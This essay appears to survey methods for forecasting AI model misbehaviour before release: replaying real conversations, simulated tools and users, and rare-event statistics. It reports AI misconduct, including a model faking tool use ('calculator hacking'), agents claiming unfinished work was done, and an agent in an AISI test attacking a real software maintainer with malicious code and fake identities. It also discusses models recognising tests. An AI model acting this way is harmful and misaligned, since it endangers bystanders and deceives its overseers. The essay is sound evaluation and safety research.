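OpenAI avoids inventing the user at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that replays conversations from an old model with a new one before its release. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
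2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, and then freeze the instructions for the judge model that grades each kind. The share of replies that the judge flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

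Suppose a user spent four messages discussing a tenancy dispute with the old model and then asked for a letter to the landlord. The new model would be given the whole discussion, including the old model's answers, and write the letter. The user never reads this new letter, so the replay doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

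Freezing the judge's instructions matters because a change in grading could otherwise look like a change in the model, but freezing them doesn't make the grading correct. If the judge misses half of all lies about tool use, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers automatically removed identifying information and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to this part of ChatGPT's use, and would be less useful to a company whose staff mainly upload contracts, for example.

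For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although their method included an improvement made after the model's release. They produced the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer about to release a model mainly wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from replayed conversations with forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts got 7 right (54%), about as good as guessing.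 The challenging prompts cover only forbidden content, but across all the kinds of misbehaviour in the study, replays got the direction right 84% of the time.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap is large and has an obvious explanation. Prompts that made an old model fail reveal little about how the new model handles the millions of ordinary messages that nobody saved.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error in the size of a forecast was a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The researchers calculated each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. For example, if the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

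For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model worked about as well as the replay forecasts. The replay forecasts were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but they were no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Many of GPT-5.4's rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was hard to beat.

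Replays beat the simple assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most. But a developer can tell which changes were large only after release. Before release, the developer has 20 forecasts, some of which predict changes that won't happen.

The worst prediction concerned calculator hacking, a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

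To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how the replay ran. Most of the largest errors, including this one, had this cause. If the replay had reproduced the real product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues had expected changes in what users ask to matter more. They suspect the main cause was the software that produced the replies, which differed from the real product's software, and say they have since fixed this.

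Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the auditing step. When the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated auditor found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the worst failures.

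### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. They also searched the target model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. The table's scheming tests check for covert disobedience, and its reward hacking tests include impossible coding tasks.

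| | Real use | Replays | Tests of scheming | Tests of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The classifier recognised four other sets of tests, which measure ability in coding, mathematics and research questions, almost as easily, identifying between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each set. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing their homework.

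Testers should not treat these measures as interchangeable. In the second row, GPT-5.2 could identify every reward hacking test when asked, but it mentioned an evaluation in only 1.2% of them. In the rest, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have noticed and not written it down. Searching for such remarks therefore gives a minimum for awareness, and asking the model to classify the tests gives something closer to a maximum.

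On all three measures, replays looked almost the same as real use. This is the study's strongest result, and it is not surprising, because the user's side of a replay is real. For the same reason, replays, like real use, contain few situations in which a model could do something drastic. Developers who want to test how a model handles those situations still have to invent them.

### Using public conversations

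Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. These users may have avoided sensitive subjects, and the conversations were two to three years old by the time of the study.

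WildChat worked better than this suggests. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful for spotting large differences but too low to settle a close comparison.

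The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished work or promising to continue a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found that the raw errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few very rare behaviours could inflate that figure, but a second measure, which allows for small counts, also showed significantly larger errors. Many of the WildChat conversations in their sample were too short to give a model much opportunity to lie about a long task. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

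Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which makes some kinds of deception harder to judge. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a judge needs to see that the model had doubts to decide whether it hid them.

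### Why WildChat and Petri agree

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They collected replies to 10,000 prompts from each of 15 models and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and their ranking on WildChat was nearly the same as their ranking on Petri. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

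This is odd, because Petri's long, invented dramas have almost nothing in common with WildChat's mostly short and ordinary requests.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, anyone with a public dataset could learn something about how a model would act in a crisis. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or complying too eagerly, and only a little on the rare, serious failures its scenarios are designed to find. In that case, the two methods agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking is strong evidence about sabotage.

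The second explanation seems more likely because it needs fewer assumptions. Newer models tend to improve in many ways at once, and any two measures that reflect this improvement will rank models in a similar order. A better check would ignore overall scores and compare WildChat with Petri's results for a single serious behaviour, such as undermining oversight, among models released at about the same time.

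The judge, GPT-5.4, may also skew the ranking by favouring OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. A judge from another company would be a more convincing check.

### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is simple when the model only has to write text. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times, and the files and websites will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this problem but create a more serious risk, since a model that tends to delete files or leak data could do so during the test.

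Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent asks to open a file, the simulator writes plausible contents for it. With the simulator alone, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

They then gave the simulator four kinds of help. It could see the original session and repeat the same result if the new agent made the same request. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time. It could look up how tools had responded to similar requests in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services. With all four, the realism win rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

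This experiment used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with coding agents. It was mostly meant to predict how the new GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. As a check, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original sessions.

The 49.5% win rate is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. First, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the test was partly circular. Second, the record of the original session helps most when the new agent does what the old one did. If the new agent tries something the old one didn't, which is what a safety tester most wants to see, the simulator has to invent a response. Williams and colleagues mention this limit, but the average win rate doesn't show how large it is. They could measure it by calculating the win rate separately for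 sessions in which the new agent departed early from the old one's path.

### Realism and containment

A test in July 2026 showed what can go wrong with real tools. AISI was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer systems by having each agent try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To match the conditions a skilled human attacker would have, AISI gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

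AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It has found no evidence of resulting harm.

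The task partly caused this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted way to succeed. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed.

Mythos 5 seems to have shown the more dangerous effect of awareness, in which a model misbehaves because it believes nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic found the same bias in a group of related incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

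Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning includes a remark that everything is simulated. The incident supports this advice, since the same remark accompanied an attack on a real person. A model that is careless about whether its victims are real is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone.

However, models may still recognise simulated copies as tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these copies, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training has improved the models or they have become better at recognising the test.

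AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is building finer controls over what agents can access, as well as monitoring that can block actions during a test. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly (AISI, 2026).

These controls will make tests less realistic, but perhaps not by much. The simulated copies reproduced the attacks without putting a real maintainer at risk. AISI could build them because it already knew what to include. Before July, it had not expected an agent to target outsiders, so a simulation built then would probably not have included a maintainer. Testers who block internet access can recover some of the lost realism by adding bystanders, other companies' systems and public websites to the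 simulation, even when the task doesn't require them.

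## Covering rare events and estimating how often they happen

A realistic test can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Generated data helps because testers can make dangerous situations as common as they like. They then need human data to estimate the failure rate in real use from the failures in this artificial sample.

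### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent test cases show no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

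By this rule, it takes about 30 million clean cases to rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million with 95% confidence, and a person or a judge model has to check every reply. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand would leave 30,000 false alarms for people to read.

The limit applies only to the population the cases came from, which is easy to forget when most of the cases are harmless. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the paper's authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. By the rule of three, such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all Ash conversations.

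But only six of the 600 conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in such conversations (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The same study's search of 20,000 conversations is more informative. It found 80 crisis conversations that a separate safety classifier had missed, and Ash offered resources in 77 of them.

### Enriched samples and reweighting

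An enriched sample contains far more dangerous cases than real use does. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying the failure rate in each group of cases by that group's share of real traffic.

For example, suppose crisis conversations make up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic. A team generates 2,000 crisis prompts, and the chatbot fails on 10 of them, or 0.5%. The estimated rate of crisis failures is 0.001 × 0.005, or five per million conversations. If the team had drawn 2,000 ordinary conversations instead, it could have expected about two crisis conversations and 0.01 crisis failures.

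Ten failures in 2,000 prompts are compatible with failure rates from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so the estimate could be from 2.4 to 9.2 per million. This range allows only for chance. If the chatbot fails on 2% of messages from real people in crisis, the true figure is 20 per million, four times the estimate. Generating another 200,000 prompts would narrow the range but would not correct this error.

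A few hundred real messages could reveal an error this large. Among 500 real crisis messages, the team should expect 10 failures if the failure rate is 2%, but only two or three if it is 0.5%. Finding 500 such messages means searching about half a million conversations, which a developer can do but an outsider usually can't. The developer can then use the same messages to check later models until the messages become outdated.

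The 0.1% must also come from real traffic, preferably from the same product. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In the random sample of Ash conversations, 1% involved suicide risk or self-harm. These figures count different things, but they differ enough that a team using another product's number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change its estimates.

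Reweighting worked well in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that people add to AI agents. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills included scripts, so the researchers raised that share to 40% in the sample they categorised, to get enough examples of flawed code. In that sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Reweighting by script use and source website lowered the figure to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automatic scan found in the whole collection. The correction worked partly because the researchers could count how many skills in the whole collection had scripts.

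Reweighting can also go wrong when the generator rarely produces an important type of case. Suppose 10% of real crisis messages use coded language, but only two of the 2,000 generated ones do. Each of those two then stands for 100 messages. If the chatbot fails on one of them, the estimated failure rate jumps, and if it handles both correctly, the estimated failure rate for coded messages is zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even though the enriched sample contains more failures overall. Reweighting also cannot correct for types of message that the generator never writes.

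### Concentrating on the cases that fail

Researchers can save a lot of computing power if they know exactly how likely each case is in the population they study. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote maths problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made every combination equally likely. The failures were heavily concentrated. For example, in a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

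The method starts with random problems, notes which values appear in the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. It corrects for this by giving less weight to failures on the problems it drew too often. A failure on a problem drawn 50 times as often as in random sampling counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The method reached the same precision as random sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. With random sampling, measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10% would take about 10 million runs.

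To avoid extreme weights, Kim and colleagues kept drawing some problems from the original population. If a tenth of the sample comes from there, no failure can have a weight above ten. But the method needs some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to measure, and those cases most resemble a one-in-10-million catastrophe.

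A model may also give a bad answer to the same question only once in thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of them got at least one harmful answer when each was tried 10,000 times.

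Angell and colleagues estimated such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated asking needs. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the unaltered model was to write it, relative to the altered one. Testers can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other ways of asking the same thing.

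In both studies, the researchers could calculate the weights exactly because they had defined the population themselves. Nobody has a formula for how likely a frightened person is to send a particular message. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing a population of prompts, using a mathematical rule that turns random numbers into strings of words. Their method keeps the prompts that get the worst replies, searches for similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst thousandth of that population.

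As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate, for instance, how often a model runs on far too long. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same strange prompts, but Eshra and colleagues state that these are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

### Forecasting from near misses

All these methods deliberately cause failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this can itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works even if no failure happens during the test. The method measures how close the model came to failing on each query and extrapolates from the queries where it came closest.

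The starting point is a query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. Two queries may both look safe when a tester tries them once, although one has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the other 0.001%. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher score means a greater risk. The reason for this odd-looking scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The highest values in many kinds of data follow a pattern called a Gumbel distribution. When they do, the share of queries above a given score, *S*(ψ), falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

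log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then look for *Q*(*n*), the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. By definition, *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, and the logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*. Substituting this into the line gives −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The minus sign before *b* in the paper's version of this step is an error. The last step turns the score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

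Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line with *a* = −4.51 and *b* = −15.62. The forecasts for larger numbers of queries are then as follows:

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (seen in the test) | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (seen in the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.91 | 8.3% |

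The riskiest query in the test would cause a failure only once in a thousand tries, so the tester would probably see no failures. But among 100,000 queries, the tester should expect one that causes a failure about once in twelve tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, averaged an error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

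The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, but a developer who relied on a single forecast would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating the risk.

These results also depend on the assumption that test queries and queries in real use come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The study therefore shows that a small sample can predict a larger sample of the same kind, but not that generated queries can predict what real users will send. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

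### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

They trace the errors to three causes. The first is noise, because ten scores are a small sample. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, noise tends to push the forecast up, which fits the finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second is that the true line may bend, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction. The third is that real use may include a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set doesn't contain, which always pushes the forecast down.

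Schwarzer and Niekum tested this last cause with an experiment in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, found by an automatic search. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891, representing real use, has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set has no strong attacks, a line fitted to its ordinary prompts can't predict the worst case. The test set was a random sample that was too small, but a generator that can't write strong attacks would miss them even in a million prompts.

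As a remedy, they propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the model safer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not trained on.

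A model trained this way could learn to score as safe while still behaving unsafely, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks. But their models were small, and the training needs risk scores for a set of queries as large as the deployment being forecast. A developer who has those scores already knows much of what they would learn from the forecast, so the method seems most useful when similar forecasts have to be made repeatedly.

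Angell and colleagues improve a different part of the forecast by estimating the chance of any harmful answer with fewer samples. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too many samples. Forecasting that chance directly makes the near misses more meaningful, but it doesn't supply missing kinds of query.

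### How automated driving deals with rare crashes

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem years earlier. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

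Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, sped up testing by making the traffic around the car more dangerous. The simulated vehicles drive normally most of the time, but a trained model occasionally makes one cut in or brake at a bad moment. Because most driving is uneventful, the researchers made the training data "dense" by keeping only the critical moments.

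The results then need reweighting. If a human driver would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated driver does so once in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues reported that this approach made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The weights are only as accurate as the model of normal driving used to calculate them, so researchers check that model against road data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes such a check for a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Before adding any extra danger, the researchers ran the simulated traffic and counted 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulation also roughly reproduced the mix of crash types and road layouts in records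 from Ann Arbor, which makes it less likely that the total was right only because errors cancelled out.

This is much better evidence of realism than most chatbot tests have, but it concerns traffic among human drivers. It doesn't show whether people drive differently near a driverless car, and only records from automated cars on real roads can confirm a predicted crash rate for those cars.

A simulator can also produce the right number of rear-end collisions for the wrong reasons, such as drivers who never try to brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that generated crashes must be realistic both in the moments before impact and in the overall mix of crash types. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide how the simulated drivers behave.

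Chatbot testers could copy this approach by having their generator look up real incidents before it writes a case. The check against crash records would be harder to copy. Police record many road crashes independently of the carmaker, but when a chatbot gives a suicidal user bad advice, the only record is often in the company's own logs. Companies could make outside checks possible by publishing how common different kinds of crisis conversation are, even if the conversations stay private.

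### Why generators lose rare cases

Language models rarely produce unusual examples unless asked. They learn which words are likely to come next, and common settings for generating text exclude the least likely words at each step. Further training on human ratings tends to favour familiar, well-formed answers. A request for 2,000 messages from people in crisis will therefore produce many articulate descriptions of distress and few that are confused or misspelled.

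Even a generator that reproduced real proportions perfectly would miss many rare cases. If one crisis message in 10,000 is of a certain type, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. Testers can solve this by requesting the type by name, but only if they know it exists.

The loss can become permanent if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Suppose one example in 1,000 is of a rare type, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 examples for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them is of the rare type, in which case the successor has nothing to learn it from. If the type survives, it could still be lost in any later generation, and once lost it would not return. This example is simplified, because real models can sometimes combine what they know into something new.

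Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Rare content disappears early, while the output may still look normal. Later, the text loses most of its resemblance to the original. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

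Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers have little reason to throw away their old data at each step. They showed that in a simple statistical model, the error grows with every generation if new synthetic data replaces the old. If the synthetic data is added to all earlier data, including the original human data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

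The reply is convincing about overall quality, and a developer who keeps human data in the mix has little reason to fear complete collapse. It is less reassuring about rare cases, because a model can get much worse at something that makes up one case in 100,000 while its average error stays within the limit. The human share of the data also shrinks as synthetic data accumulates. After nine synthetic batches, each as large as the original human data, only a tenth of the total is human. Developers who care about rare cases should therefore keep the human examples of them and give them extra weight in training.

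For a team that generates its test prompts once, from a model trained largely on human text, model collapse is a smaller risk than ordinary gaps in what the generator writes. One Ash user created a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not flag it. Few generators would write such a message unless prompted to.

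A team can find out how many cases like this a generated test lacks by setting aside some real rare conversations, generating the test without them, and having clinicians count how many have no close match in the test.

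## Simulated users compared with real people

Replaying a real conversation yields only one new reply from the target model, so testers who want to continue the conversation need a user to keep responding. A simulated user can do this at far lower cost than a person. But its responses affect what the target model does next, so a simulated user that behaves unlike real people can change the test result.

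### Two ways to make a simulated user

Developers usually simulate users by prompting an ordinary chat model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt, which tells the model to act as a human user, summarizes what that user wants, and gives some advice, such as not to be too detailed. Some developers add a personality, such as "impatient", or start with a real person's opening message. The basic version needs no human data.

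The other way to simulate users is to train a model on real user messages. Developers take a collection such as WildChat, have a model summarise what each user wanted, and train a second model to write the user's side of the conversation from that summary. UserLM, the best-known example, was trained on WildChat this way.

Both safety testing and training use simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a test of how chatbots affect people, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play every user. Sonnet 5 is given a persona and a hidden adversarial goal, and talks to each target model for up to six turns. Using one simulator throughout makes the comparison repeatable, but any bias in that simulator will recur across the tests.

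### The same shopping tasks with people and with models

The most direct way to compare simulated users with real people is to give both the same tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation*, using the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a public test of customer service agents. The customer gets a short brief, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent has to look up the order, follow the shop's rules and change the database. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the one correct state and its messages contain all the information the customer needed.

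The researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks with simulated customers, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent could therefore report scores nine points apart. Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer more capably or seen the tasks in training, but the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

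To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants from the other three countries were all between 18 and 34.

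### Calculating the calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch with a calibration error. At each difficulty level *i*, they took the gap between the agent's success rate with real users, *hᵢ*, and with simulated users, *sᵢ*. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its share of the real conversations, *wᵢ*:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Suppose a test has only two levels:

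| | Share of real conversations | Success with real users | Success with simulated users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Easy tasks | 60% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 15, or 17 points. Yet overall success is 54% with real users and 55% with simulated ones, because the simulator's underestimates on hard tasks nearly cancel its overestimates on easy ones. Comparing only these totals would make the simulator look nearly perfect.

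In the study, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Some of the "0%" tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have completed some of them in a second round of simulated runs too. This problem can't explain differences in the agent's success rate between groups of people, because that comparison doesn't involve simulated users.

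### Differences between groups of users

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
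| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

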